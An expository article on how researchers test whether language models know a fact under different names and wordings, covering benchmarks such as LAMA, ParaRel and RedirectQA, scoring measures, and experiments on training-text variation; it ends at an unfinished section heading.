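# Measuring whether a language model knows a fact across different names and phrasings

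## What does one correct answer leave unsettled?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. As it learns to do this, it also learns facts, such as who wrote a book or what a person did for a living. Researchers measure how many by asking the model questions without giving it documents or a search engine. Most of these tests ask each question once, in one wording. But a fact can be worded in many ways, and a model can answer correctly for one wording and not another. Measuring knowledge across names and phrasings means asking about the same fact many times, under different names and in different sentences, and scoring all the answers together.

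### Facts and the words for them

Researchers usually represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright). They take triples in bulk from Wikidata, a free database edited by volunteers, where each entry stands for a thing rather than a word. An entry has one main name, called its label, and often several alternative names, called aliases. Wikimedia Deutschland's *Glossary* gives the example of entry Q2, which has the label "Earth" and aliases such as "Tellus" and "Blue Planet".

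A language model receives only a string of words, not the entry itself. Any string that expresses the subject, relation or object is a surface form of it. For example, "playwright" and "dramatist" are two surface forms of one object. A template fixes the wording of the relation and leaves a slot for the subject, as in "[X] worked as a". Filling the slot with a name produces a phrasing, which is one complete prompt. Three names and four templates make twelve phrasings of a single fact, and the answer can also be worded in more than one way.

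### The probability of an answer

A grader marks an answer only as right or wrong, but the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), based on the text so far. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. After the question and the cue "A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and once "Charles" is added to the text, it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

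The answer probability is the product of the two. Writing $q$ for the prompt:

$$P(\text{Charles Darwin} \mid q) = P(\text{Charles} \mid q) \times P(\text{Darwin} \mid q, \text{Charles})$$

If the first factor were 0.80 and the second 0.95 (invented figures), the answer would have a probability of 0.76. For an answer of $n$ tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$ the same step repeats:

$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

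The chain rule of probability gives a name's probability exactly, as the product of each token's probability given the text before it. This affects scoring because each further token multiplies the total by a number no greater than one, so a long correct name tends to get a lower probability than a short one. "Darwin" alone and "Charles Darwin" also get separate probabilities, although a human reader would accept either.

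Many companies do not show these probabilities for their models. An experimenter can instead run the same prompt several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often the right answer comes up. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each question this way.

### LAMA and the single template

Work on the problem grew out of a test from 2019, which is now history as far as its scores go. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, asked whether a language model could stand in for a database of facts. Their test, LAMA (for LAnguage Model Analysis), turns each fact into a sentence with a blank. For the relations they took from Wikidata, they wrote one template apiece by hand, filled in the subject, and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens for the missing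 object. By their definition the model knew the fact if it could fill the blank correctly, and their main score was the share of facts for which the object came first:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y'} P(y' \mid x, t_r)$$

Here $x$ is the subject's name, $t_r$ is the one template for relation $r$, and $\hat{y}$ is the top prediction. The largest part of LAMA covered 41 relations with at most 1,000 facts each. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, ranked the right object first for 32.3% of facts, averaged over relations. A baseline that always named the relation's most common object scored 22.0%. The right object was in BERT's top ten about 60% of the time, so the score depended a good deal on counting only the top prediction.

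BERT is tiny by present standards, and it fills in blanks, whereas current models continue a text. LAMA also included only single-token objects, so scoring them didn't require the chain rule, and "Charles Darwin" could not have been an answer.

Petroni and colleagues found that, for some relations, some other templates worked better than their own and some worked worse. They concluded that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model knows. They defended using a single template by comparing the model to a database, which also responds to only one name for a relation. If the database has "works-for", a query for "is-working-for" finds nothing. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the main appeal of language models is that people can query them in ordinary language.

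Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for better templates to raise that lower bound. Without any change to the model, using one improved template per relation raised the score of BERT-base (the smaller version) from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several templates raised it to 39.6%.

In one of their examples, a change of wording corrected BERT's top answer without making the correct answer more probable. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft first, which is the correct answer. The probability of "Microsoft" was about 11% under both wordings, and the ranking changed because the probability of "Intel" fell from about 35% to 10%. Anyone recording only the top answer would conclude that the second wording had brought out the fact.

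*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is more refined than LAMA, but it still tests each fact with only one wording. It cut a popular OpenAI test from 4,326 questions to 1,000, correcting wrong answers and deleting questions that closely resembled one another. A typical item is the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. The model answers in free text, a second model grades the answer, and the score accounts for questions the model declines to attempt. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, still had the test in its evaluation suite in August 2026.

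### The Swan of Avon

"Swan of Avon" is a nickname for Shakespeare. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, tested it on three small models of the time: Meta's LLaMA, and Alpaca and Vicuna, which other groups had made by training LLaMA further to follow instructions. Alpaca continued "William Shakespeare worked as a" with "a playwright, poet, and actor", but continued "The occupation of Swan of Avon was:" with "that of a boatman". LLaMA and Vicuna also got the first prompt right, but on the second LLaMA's answer was a British cargo ship and Vicuna's was a paddle steamer. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have concluded either that all three models knew the fact or that none did, depending on the prompt.

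A model that fails like this may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but not retrieve it from that name. The first explanation is unlikely for Shakespeare, because all three models readily produced "playwright" under his ordinary name. The ships suggest that the models treated the nickname as the name of a vessel. If so, they lacked a different fact, which is that the Swan of Avon is Shakespeare.

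The example doesn't show that the name caused the error, though, because the two prompts differ in their template as well as in the name. The model might also have failed on "The occupation of William Shakespeare was:". (Dong and colleagues built a probability-based score, the Knowledge Assessment Risk Ratio or KaRR, that covers many names and templates together.) To isolate the effect of the name, the experimenter has to keep the rest of the question fixed.

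Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, took alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send a reader who types "NYT" to The New York Times. When they asked Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, for David Guetta's occupation, it answered "DJ". When they used his pseudonym Jack Back, it answered "actor". An alternative name can also work when the main name fails. Asked which sport José García Castro plays, the model wrongly answered baseball, but it correctly answered soccer when the question called him Pepillo II. So a wrong answer under the main name does not establish that the model lacks the fact, and the name Wikipedia's editors prefer may not be the one that works best for a model.

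Calderon and colleagues call the two readings "empty shelves" (the fact is missing) and "lost keys" (the fact is stored but out of reach). Marking an answer right or wrong can't distinguish them, yet they need different remedies. A larger model or more training data could supply a missing fact, while changes to later training could make a stored one easier to recall. To tell the two apart, the researchers gave each model the opening of a Wikipedia article, up to the point where the fact appears, and counted the fact as stored if the model could supply it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading models of 2025, had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts. Yet when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first, they could not recall 25–33% of the facts.

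For those models, failing to recall a stored fact was a more common problem than not having stored it, at least for Wikipedia facts, which developers are especially likely to include in training. But not all of the shortfall comes from wording. A fact counted as known only if the model answered correctly under two phrasings in each of two directions. For example, the model had to name the club where a band first played when given the band, and name the band when given the club.

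### Three measures that come apart

LAMA and SimpleQA Verified both use single-prompt accuracy, the share of facts that the model answers correctly when each comes in one phrasing. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, report two other scores alongside it, using ParaRel, their collection of reworded LAMA templates. Consistency is the share of pairs of phrasings of the same fact that get the same answer, right or wrong. A fact with $n$ phrasings has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to compare. Consistent accuracy is the share of facts that the model answers correctly in every phrasing.

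An imaginary model, with three facts in three phrasings each, is enough to pull the measures apart. For Shakespeare, phrasing 2 uses the nickname.

| Fact triple | Phrasing 1 | Phrasing 2 | Phrasing 3 | Matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Wales, capital, Cardiff) | Cardiff | Cardiff | Cardiff | 3 of 3 |
| (William Shakespeare, occupation, playwright) | playwright | boatman | playwright | 1 of 3 |
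| (Yahoo! Messenger, developer, Yahoo) | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | 3 of 3 |

With phrasing 1 alone, the model gets two of the three facts right, so single-prompt accuracy is 67%. With phrasing 2 alone, it would be 33%. Seven of the nine pairs match, so consistency is 78%. The model gets only the Welsh capital right in every phrasing, so consistent accuracy is 33%.

In the bottom row, consistency is misleading because the imaginary model gives the same wrong answer about Yahoo! Messenger every time. Elazar and colleagues found that a real model, BERT-large, answered "Microsoft" under three different wordings, even though the product's name contains the correct answer. They also scored a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the relation's most common object. It was 100% consistent and 23.1% accurate. A high consistency score is therefore evidence of knowledge only if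 the answers are also right.

Nishida and colleagues use "consistent" more loosely, for any pair of answers that are both right or both wrong, even if the wrong answers differ. Given three wordings of a prompt for the developer of iCloud, BERT-large answered Microsoft, Google and Sony, all of which are wrong. None of those pairs are consistent under the definition of Elazar and colleagues, but all of them would be under Nishida and colleagues' definition.

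Consistent accuracy depends on how many phrasings the tester tries. Adding a phrasing can remove a fact from the count but never add one, so two models' figures are comparable only if both models were tested on the same set of phrasings. Consistency, by contrast, can rise or fall as phrasings are added.

Repeating a test in a second wording and comparing the two totals does not help much either. If phrasing 2 had drawn "Yahoo" for the third fact, the first two columns would both score 67%, even though the grades for two of the three facts would differ between them. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 13 models, the strongest of them GPT-4.1, on factual and mathematical questions. Rewording typically shifted overall accuracy by no more than five percentage points. But in the worst cases, 23% of questions got a different grade after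 rewording, and 47% of the sets of equivalent questions contained conflicting answers.

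## How often does the answer change when only the name or the wording changes?

To measure how often answers change, experimenters test each fact in all its phrasings and compare the model's answers. Most vary one part at a time, either the template that expresses the relation or the name of the subject.

### Rewording the relation

Elazar and colleagues varied the template. Their collection, ParaRel, expands LAMA's one template per relation to 328 templates for 38 relations, with 2 to 20 per relation. For the relation between a television series and the network that first showed it, ParaRel includes both "[X] originally aired on" and "[X] premiered on". The team kept LAMA's templates and the accurate ones from Jiang and colleagues' automatic rewordings. They took more from Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and the object, and wrote the rest themselves.

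ParaRel also limits the possible answers to the objects that its data contain for each relation, so for a birthplace the model ranks only places. In LAMA, a model could fill the blank with a word such as "tv", which fits the sentence but doesn't name a network. The limit makes the test easier, which is one reason BERT-large scores higher on ParaRel than on LAMA.

The table gives the results of BERT-large and the most-common-object baseline for the 31 relations in which each subject has only one right object.

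| Measure | BERT-large | Most common object |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt accuracy (LAMA's template) | 48.1% | 23.1% |
| Consistency | 61.1% | 100% |
| Consistent accuracy | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| Right under at least one template | 65.7% | 23.2% |

BERT-large therefore answered about 30% of the facts correctly under every template, about 36% under some templates but not others, and about 34% under none. With LAMA's template alone, it answered 48.1% correctly, but it got roughly two in five of those facts wrong under at least one other template. It answered another 18% of all facts correctly only under templates that LAMA didn't use.

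The consistent accuracy of 29.5% is also only about six percentage points above that of the baseline, which ignores the subject. Part of BERT-large's score may likewise come from favoring a common object regardless of the template.

Consistency varied widely between relations, at 92% for capitals and 44% for owners. BERT-large gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs even when the two templates shared their vocabulary and syntax and differed only in things like tense or word order.

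Elazar and colleagues then tried to make BERT-base more consistent by training it further on three relations, with a penalty whenever its probabilities for the candidate objects differed between templates. On 25 other relations, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and consistent accuracy from 27.3% to 33.2%. When they kept the penalty but left out the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, which is worse than always naming the most common object.

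### Larger models and retrieved passages

Models larger than BERT do better on the same test. Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, first corrected ParaRel, which listed some subjects twice with different objects. For example, it gave both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD, a games console, so either answer would be marked wrong once. The corrected version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts.

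The models tested were Meta's LLaMA, in four sizes, and Atlas, a much smaller model that retrieves 20 Wikipedia passages for each prompt and uses them to answer. In the table below, the last column is consistent accuracy divided by single-prompt accuracy. It estimates the share of facts a model gets right with LAMA's template that it also gets right with all the other templates.

| Model | Single-prompt accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Share that survives rewording |
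|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (340 million parameters) | 48% | 60% | 29% | 60% |
| LLaMA 7B | 67% | 67% | 36% | 54% |
| LLaMA 65B | 75% | 71% | 43% | 57% |
| Atlas-base (330 million, with retrieval) | 80% | 74% | 42% | 53% |
| Atlas-large (880 million, with retrieval) | 81% | 77% | 47% | 58% |

Scale and retrieval both raised every measure that Hagström and colleagues reported, but the last column hardly changes. With a single prompt per fact, LLaMA 65B answered correctly on far more facts than BERT-large, but it failed on about the same proportion of them when the wording changed. The gap between single-prompt accuracy and consistent accuracy was 19 percentage points for BERT-large and 32 for LLaMA 65B.

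The Atlas results are surprising because a model that can look up the answer shouldn't depend much on how it recalls facts. One possible cause is that different wordings retrieve different passages. To test this, Hagström and colleagues retrieved passages for one wording and gave the model those passages for every wording. Atlas-base's consistency rose from 74% to 79%, and its accuracy stayed at 80%. The model still gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs despite reading identical passages, so wording also affects how a model uses the text it is given, not only how it recalls what it learned in training.

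Some of the inconsistency comes from the test itself. The candidate birthplaces include both Glasgow and Scotland, so a model that gives one answer and then the other counts as inconsistent even though both may be true. Some templates are also awkward English, such as "died at Edinburgh". Hagström and colleagues found that both problems affected the consistency of every model they tested. A model with a ParaRel score of 71% may therefore have contradicted itself in fewer than 29% of pairs.

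### Models from 2025

More recent tests mostly use whole questions instead of fill-in-the-blank sentences. Faghih and colleagues reworded questions from SimpleQA, the OpenAI test that Haas and colleagues later shortened and corrected. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording and averaged 37.4% across all the wordings. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it scored 76.3% in the original wording and averaged 73.7%.

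The same experiment produced the high rates of changed grades reported in the previous section, but not every changed grade means that the model gained or lost a correct answer. Answers were graded correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5, an older model, was correct on 9.1% of the SimpleQA questions in the original wording and on 6.8% when each question was given its most frequent grade across all wordings. Even if those two groups had no questions in common, only about 16% of questions could have moved into or out of "correct", yet 21.8% of the grades changed. The other changes, at least about 6% of all questions, must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. These changes show that the model's responses are unstable, but not whether it knows the fact.

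A model's answers can vary less on multiple-choice questions. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), each question had four options and was worded six ways, yet only a minority of models chose the same option almost every time.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested two leading commercial models of 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and several open ones. It altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning without changing the right answers. GPT-4o reworded each question in three ways. One rewording changed the vocabulary, one changed the syntax, and one could change anything. Other alterations added typing errors or told the model to adopt a persona. The table shows average accuracy, using the worst of the three rewordings for each model.

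| Model | Original | Worst rewording | Added persona | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 78.3% | 77.7% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 64.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 65.5% | 65.4% | 58.9% |

Most models lost less than one point when questions were reworded. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 5.7 points. It also lost four points when a persona was added and the question stayed the same, so the drop doesn't seem specific to rewording. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it might do better with more. They also point out that rewordings written by a language model may be easier than those written by a person, because they tend toward standard phrasing. Llama 3.1 8B gained up to three points from the rewordings.

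To measure changes in individual answers, Romanou and colleagues also split up the variance of the grades. Let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly. With a grade $Y$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{between versions}}$$

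A question adds nothing to the second term if the model gets every version right or every version wrong, and adds most if it gets half of them right. The brittleness score is the second term as a share of the sum of the two terms. For example, if a model answered all versions of one question correctly, two thirds of the versions of another and none of a third, the first term would be 0.173 and the second 0.074, so its brittleness would be 30%.

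The score was around 50% for most of the open models and lower, but still above about 25%, for the commercial models. These figures pool typing errors, stray punctuation and personas with rewordings, so they overstate the effect of rewording alone. They also include any randomness in the models' answers, because each version ran only once. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate but only slightly more stable. Three kinds of typing and spacing errors lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning and 2.8 without.

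These results suggest that ordinary rewording now lowers strong models' accuracy only slightly on average, at least when they choose an answer from a list. They don't show that the answers to individual questions have become stable. They also don't show whether a model recognizes the subject under another name, since a rewording normally keeps the name.

### Renaming the subject

Nishida and colleagues built RedirectQA to vary only the name. They took facts from Wikidata for 16 relations, such as occupation and place of birth, and looked up which Wikipedia pages redirect to each subject's article. Many redirects aren't alternative names (a book's title may redirect to its author, for example), so they picked 33 of Wikipedia's redirect categories that indicate another form of the same name or another name for the same thing. They also dropped any name that matched the label of an existing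 Wikidata entry.

RedirectQA has 14,672 fact triples and 15,888 pairs of names. Each pair has a main name, which is the article's title, and one alternative. The researchers asked each question once with each name and checked whether the grade changed. They accepted any listed name for the answer, so that "NYC" in place of "New York City" wouldn't count as a change.

| Type of alternative name | Example | Number of names | Stability of the grade |
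|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling variants | Nicolas Sarközy for Nicolas Sarkozy | 4,928 | Highest |
| Common errors | Christian Ronaldo for Cristiano Ronaldo | 2,884 | Usually in between |
| Aliases and abbreviations | Stevland Hardaway Judkins for Stevie Wonder | 8,667 | Lowest |

Some names belong to more than one type. The order was broadly the same across 13 models, ranging from Pythia with 410 million parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. None was a leading model when the study appeared in April 2026, so the strongest current models could do better. Larger models were more stable within several families, with exceptions, but no model was stable throughout. A second template for each relation gave much the same pattern.

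Among the aliases and abbreviations, initials such as "NYT" were especially difficult, while longer versions of a name were easier. Nishida and colleagues suggest that a long name may keep some of the words that help the model. A one-letter misspelling can also change the answer. Pythia-12B called Stan Coveleski a baseball player but "Stan Covaleski" an actor. Removing punctuation made no difference for J. M. Coetzee, whose birthplace the model correctly gave as Cape Town with or without the periods in his name.

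A pilot experiment gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Nishida and colleagues added alternative names to PopQA, an older set of questions about Wikidata facts, and tested Pythia-12B on 14,489 pairs of names:

| | Right under the main name | Wrong under the main name |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under the alternative** | 4,285 | 608 |
| **Wrong under the alternative** | 2,821 | 6,775 |

The grade changed in 23.7% of the 14,489 pairs. This figure is low partly because the model got nearly half of all pairs wrong under both names. Of the 7,106 pairs with a right answer under the main name, 40% had a wrong answer under the alternative. The 40% figure is more useful for a user who calls the subject by a less common name. Facts with many alternative names count several times in that figure, because the pairs cover only 4,292 facts.

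For the 608 pairs in the top right corner, the answer was right only under the alternative name. They make up 8% of the pairs with a wrong answer under the main name. Pepillo II was a similar case. Some of the 608 may be lucky guesses, because a model that doesn't recognize a name can still say "politician" or "soccer" and be right fairly often.

### How often the name appears in training text

Perhaps models learn facts for the names they read most often. If a model stored facts separately for each name, only the frequency of that name should matter, and reading about the same person under another name wouldn't help.

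Nishida and colleagues tested this on the model families with public training text. Using software that links each mention in a text to a Wikipedia article, they counted mentions of the subject under any name (the entity count) and mentions under the exact name in the question (the name count). When questions to Pythia-12B used the subject's main name, accuracy had a correlation of 0.244 with the logarithm of the entity count and 0.197 with the logarithm of the name count.

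These two figures can't settle the matter, because the counts rise and fall together. A person whom many texts mention will usually have many mentions under the main name. A partial correlation removes this overlap. It takes out the part of the name count that the entity count predicts, does the same for accuracy, and correlates what is left. With $N$ for the name count, $E$ for the entity count and $A$ for accuracy:

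$$\rho_{NA \mid E} = \frac{\rho_{NA} - \rho_{NE}\,\rho_{EA}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{NE}^2)(1-\rho_{EA}^2)}}$$

The figures for Pythia-12B imply that its two counts have a correlation of about 0.83 for main names. The numerator is then 0.197 − 0.83 × 0.244, which is almost zero, so the name count predicts accuracy only because it is correlated with the entity count. The table compares this result with those for alternative names and for a larger, newer model.

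| Model | Names in the questions | Entity count, with name count held fixed | Name count, with entity count held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Main | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Alternative | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Main | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Alternative | 0.065 | 0.114 |

The entity count keeps some predictive power in every row, which is evidence against the model storing facts separately for each name. Training text that uses one name for a person seems to help the model answer questions that use another. For alternative names, the name count also matters, so this help is incomplete. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model's memory for facts depends partly on the name used.

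The evidence for this is limited. A partial correlation of 0.148 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation in accuracy. The Pythia analysis covers only 4,284 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, because the software had to find each name at least once in the training text. That excludes many of the rarest names, where one would expect the most failures. When the researchers also removed alternative names with ten mentions or fewer, the entity count still predicted accuracy.

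They also asked Pythia-12B whether two names refer to the same thing, with questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It answered yes for 33% of the true pairs and no for 71% of the false ones, which is barely better than chance, though Pythia may simply be bad at yes-or-no questions. It did about equally well on initials and on long names, although initials caused far more wrong answers in the main test, so this probe doesn't explain why some kinds of name are harder.

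Texts about a famous person also tend to state the same facts in many different ways. A model could therefore do better on famous people because it has seen more wordings, rather than because it has connected each person's different names. Separating these explanations requires controlling the training text, not just counting mentions.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) had that control in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and generated biographies of them, each with six sentences giving the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996."

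They trained a small model from scratch on everyone's biographies. Then they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it to answer questions. Finally they asked it about the other half. The model had seen no questions about these people, so a correct answer had to come from the biography or from a guess. Only the biographies changed between the following runs.

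| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography, with the facts in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One biography, with the sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five biographies in different words, in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

The model in the top row could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact, but it couldn't use them to answer questions. A model more than five times as large, trained on the biographies 1,350 times, also failed to do so.

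The order of the sentences mattered at least as much as their wording in this experiment, though people usually cite it as showing the value of different wordings. Five orders of identical sentences gave 70%, compared with 41% for five wordings in a fixed order.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from a model's internal state at various points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could hardly ever identify the employer until just before the text named it, when its accuracy jumped from about 2% to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from earlier details, such as the birth date and university, and not from the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the model doesn't have those details to predict from. The date of birth always came straight after the name in these biographies, and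 it was the one fact the model could often give when asked (33% of the time).

With five biographies that differed in wording and order, the classifier could read all six facts almost perfectly before the text stated any of them. Only the name appeared in every version, so the model learned to rely on it.

This is a clear case of what Calderon and colleagues call lost keys, in which the model has memorized the text but can't recall the fact when asked. It also shows that fine-tuning may not make such a fact recallable. Real models should do better than the top row, because ordinary training text contains plenty of questions and plenty of celebrities, who are written about many times. Both features helped in the same experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the initial training, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, with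 only one biography of each to learn from. When some people had many biographies, accuracy also improved for those who had only one.

Later experiments support the main finding. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, used a similar set of invented people and tested the model on each person with templates it had never seen for that person, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a sentence. They, too, describe variation in the text as crucial for learning facts and not just sentences. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) extends the result to a model that had already been trained normally, Qwen 2 with 1.5 billion parameters. Further training on three differently worded documents per person gave much higher accuracy on questions than training on one.

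In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the training data include 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, such as blog posts, advertisements and forum replies. Five documents might have been enough to make the facts usable, but the larger number is closer to how facts appear in real text.

Variation in wording explains failures like those in ParaRel better than it explains failures with names. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person one full name and used that name in their question. Zucchet and colleagues describe earlier researchers' view that the model combines the tokens of a name into one internal representation, which its later layers use to look up facts about the person. If that is right, the model has to learn that "Jack Back" and "David Guetta", which have different tokens, should lead to the same facts. Varied sentences about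 David Guetta wouldn't teach it that. A direct test would give each invented person two names, state some facts under only one of them, and ask about those facts using the other.

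## Where do the alternative names and wordings come from, and do they mean the same?

An experimenter can give invented people any names. For real people and things, the names and wordings have to come from a database, existing text, or a person or program that writes new ones. A wrong answer counts against the model only if the new phrasing still asks for the same fact, and each of these sources sometimes produces phrasings that don't.

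### Names

For KaRR, Dong and colleagues collected aliases from Wikidata rather than from Wikipedia's redirects. Their collection covers 994,123 entities and 600 relations, with about 1.4 million aliases, but a few famous subjects have far more aliases than most.

| Subjects, by how often they appear in the data | Aliases per subject | Share of all facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 most frequent | 7.62 | 12.1% |
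| 500 most frequent | 4.68 | 28.3% |
| 1,000 most frequent | 3.70 | 33.7% |
| All 968,426 | 1.39 | 100% |

The average in the last row is the total number of aliases divided by the number of subjects. If every subject has at least one alias, at least 61% have exactly one.

KaRR has about 5.8 templates per relation, so a subject with 7.6 names yields about 44 phrasings of a single fact, while a subject with one name yields about six. A model with a 95% chance of answering each phrasing correctly, independently of the others, would get all six right 74% of the time but all 44 only 10% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, which narrows this gap, but requiring a right answer for every phrasing is still much stricter for famous subjects. For an obscure subject with one name, only the template varies, so the test can't show whether the model would recognize the subject under another name.

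Several things can also share a name. Hagström and colleagues found that ParaRel listed Audi as the maker of the Audi R8 twice, because Wikidata has separate entries for a racing car and a sports car with that name. This duplicate is harmless, since Audi makes both. But when Dong and colleagues asked LLaMA where Joseph Armstrong worked, it answered The Daily Telegraph under one wording and the Armstrong Company under another. Many people have had that name, and neither prompt specifies which one.

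Short names are especially likely to be ambiguous. *StaleBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, lists 1,122 aliases. Only 3.5% of them, such as "Harris", fit more than one subject in the test, but 17% of the subjects have such an alias. *StaleBench* keeps these aliases because working out who is meant is part of the test, but it gives each subject's full name the first time it states a fact. A question without any context has no earlier full name to refer back to, so Nishida and colleagues left out facts whose subject shared its main name with another Wikidata entry.

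A name can also reveal the answer. A model can say that Nokia makes the Nokia N9 without knowing anything about the product, and it can guess that the actor Jean Marais spoke French because his name is typically French. Jiang and colleagues ran some of their tests on a version of LAMA from which other researchers had removed facts that are easy to guess from the names. This version was about a fifth smaller, and scores on it were much lower. Such clues are a particular problem when a test varies the name, because a model that doesn't know the fact may still answer correctly when the alias contains the answer, then get it wrong under another alias.

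### Templates

Wikidata lists aliases for relations as well as for entities. Dong and colleagues added slots for the subject and object to each relation alias and had a language model, Flan-T5, correct the grammar. They discarded any result that lacked a subject or an object, and two people checked and corrected the rest. This produced 3,488 templates for the 600 relations.

Jiang and colleagues relied more on automation for their collection, LPAQA. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words connecting them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" gives the template "x was born in y". This method assumes that a sentence with both names states the relation, which is often false. They produced other templates by back-translation. A program translated a template into German in seven ways and each German version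 back into English in seven ways. The researchers kept the English versions with the highest probability across both translations.

The templates were ranked by how many known facts BERT completed correctly with them, not by whether they meant the same thing. For a person's religion, "x who converted to y" beat LAMA's "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 percentage points, although it is false of anyone raised in the religion. Another religion template, "y tirthankara x", suits only Jainism, because a tirthankara is a Jain spiritual teacher. For the place of death, a search of Wikipedia found "x died at his home in y", which fits only men who died at home.

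Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs* that a loose template can supply part of the answer. For the position a person held, "x is elected y" worked better than "x has the position of y", but it also rules out unelected positions such as professor. So even if the aim is only to find out whether any wording brings out the fact, a higher score from such a template doesn't necessarily mean that the tester has uncovered more knowledge.

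But some of LPAQA's gains came from changes that give no clue to the answer. Changing "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position" raised accuracy by 23 points. For BERT-base, the best templates from Wikipedia sentences scored 31.4%, barely above LAMA's 31.1%. The 34.1% reported earlier came from LAMA's own templates and back-translated versions of them.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) used back-translation to reword an entire set of test questions and found small but clear differences in scores for models of all sizes. Some of those differences may come from translation errors rather than the new wording.

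Language models now write many of the rewordings. In *UniArk*, Yang, He and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 each LAMA template with Wikidata's description of the relation and asked for 40 rewordings, including some very short and some very long ones. They removed unsuitable results by hand and repeated the process until they had enough. The resulting collection, ParaTrex, has 1,526 templates for 40 relations, or about 38 per relation, compared with about eight in ParaRel.

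To check that the rewordings kept the original meaning, Yang and colleagues showed 11 people a sample of 82, mixed with 42 templates from other relations. The judges accepted 92% of the rewordings and rejected 97% of the unrelated templates. But the unrelated templates were easy to reject. For "[X] died in [Y]", one was "[Y] was the means of expression for [X]". The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would notice a small change in meaning.

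Some of the rewordings in ParaTrex do change the meaning. One rewording of "[X] is the capital of [Y]" is "The government of [Y] is headquartered in [X]". The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its government sits in The Hague, so a model that answers both correctly would appear inconsistent. Another rewording, "[X] is the administrative division where the municipality of [Y] serves as the capital", reverses the relation. With Paris and France filled in, it makes France the capital of Paris. GPT-3.5 probably took this wording from Wikidata's description, which is similar.

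Calderon and colleagues also used a language model to write their questions, with two wordings for each direction of a fact. They then asked a model each question and discarded the question if the model gave several answers or asked for clarification. This check can catch ambiguous names and vague wordings, but it wouldn't catch a clear question about the wrong fact.

### What a filled template invites

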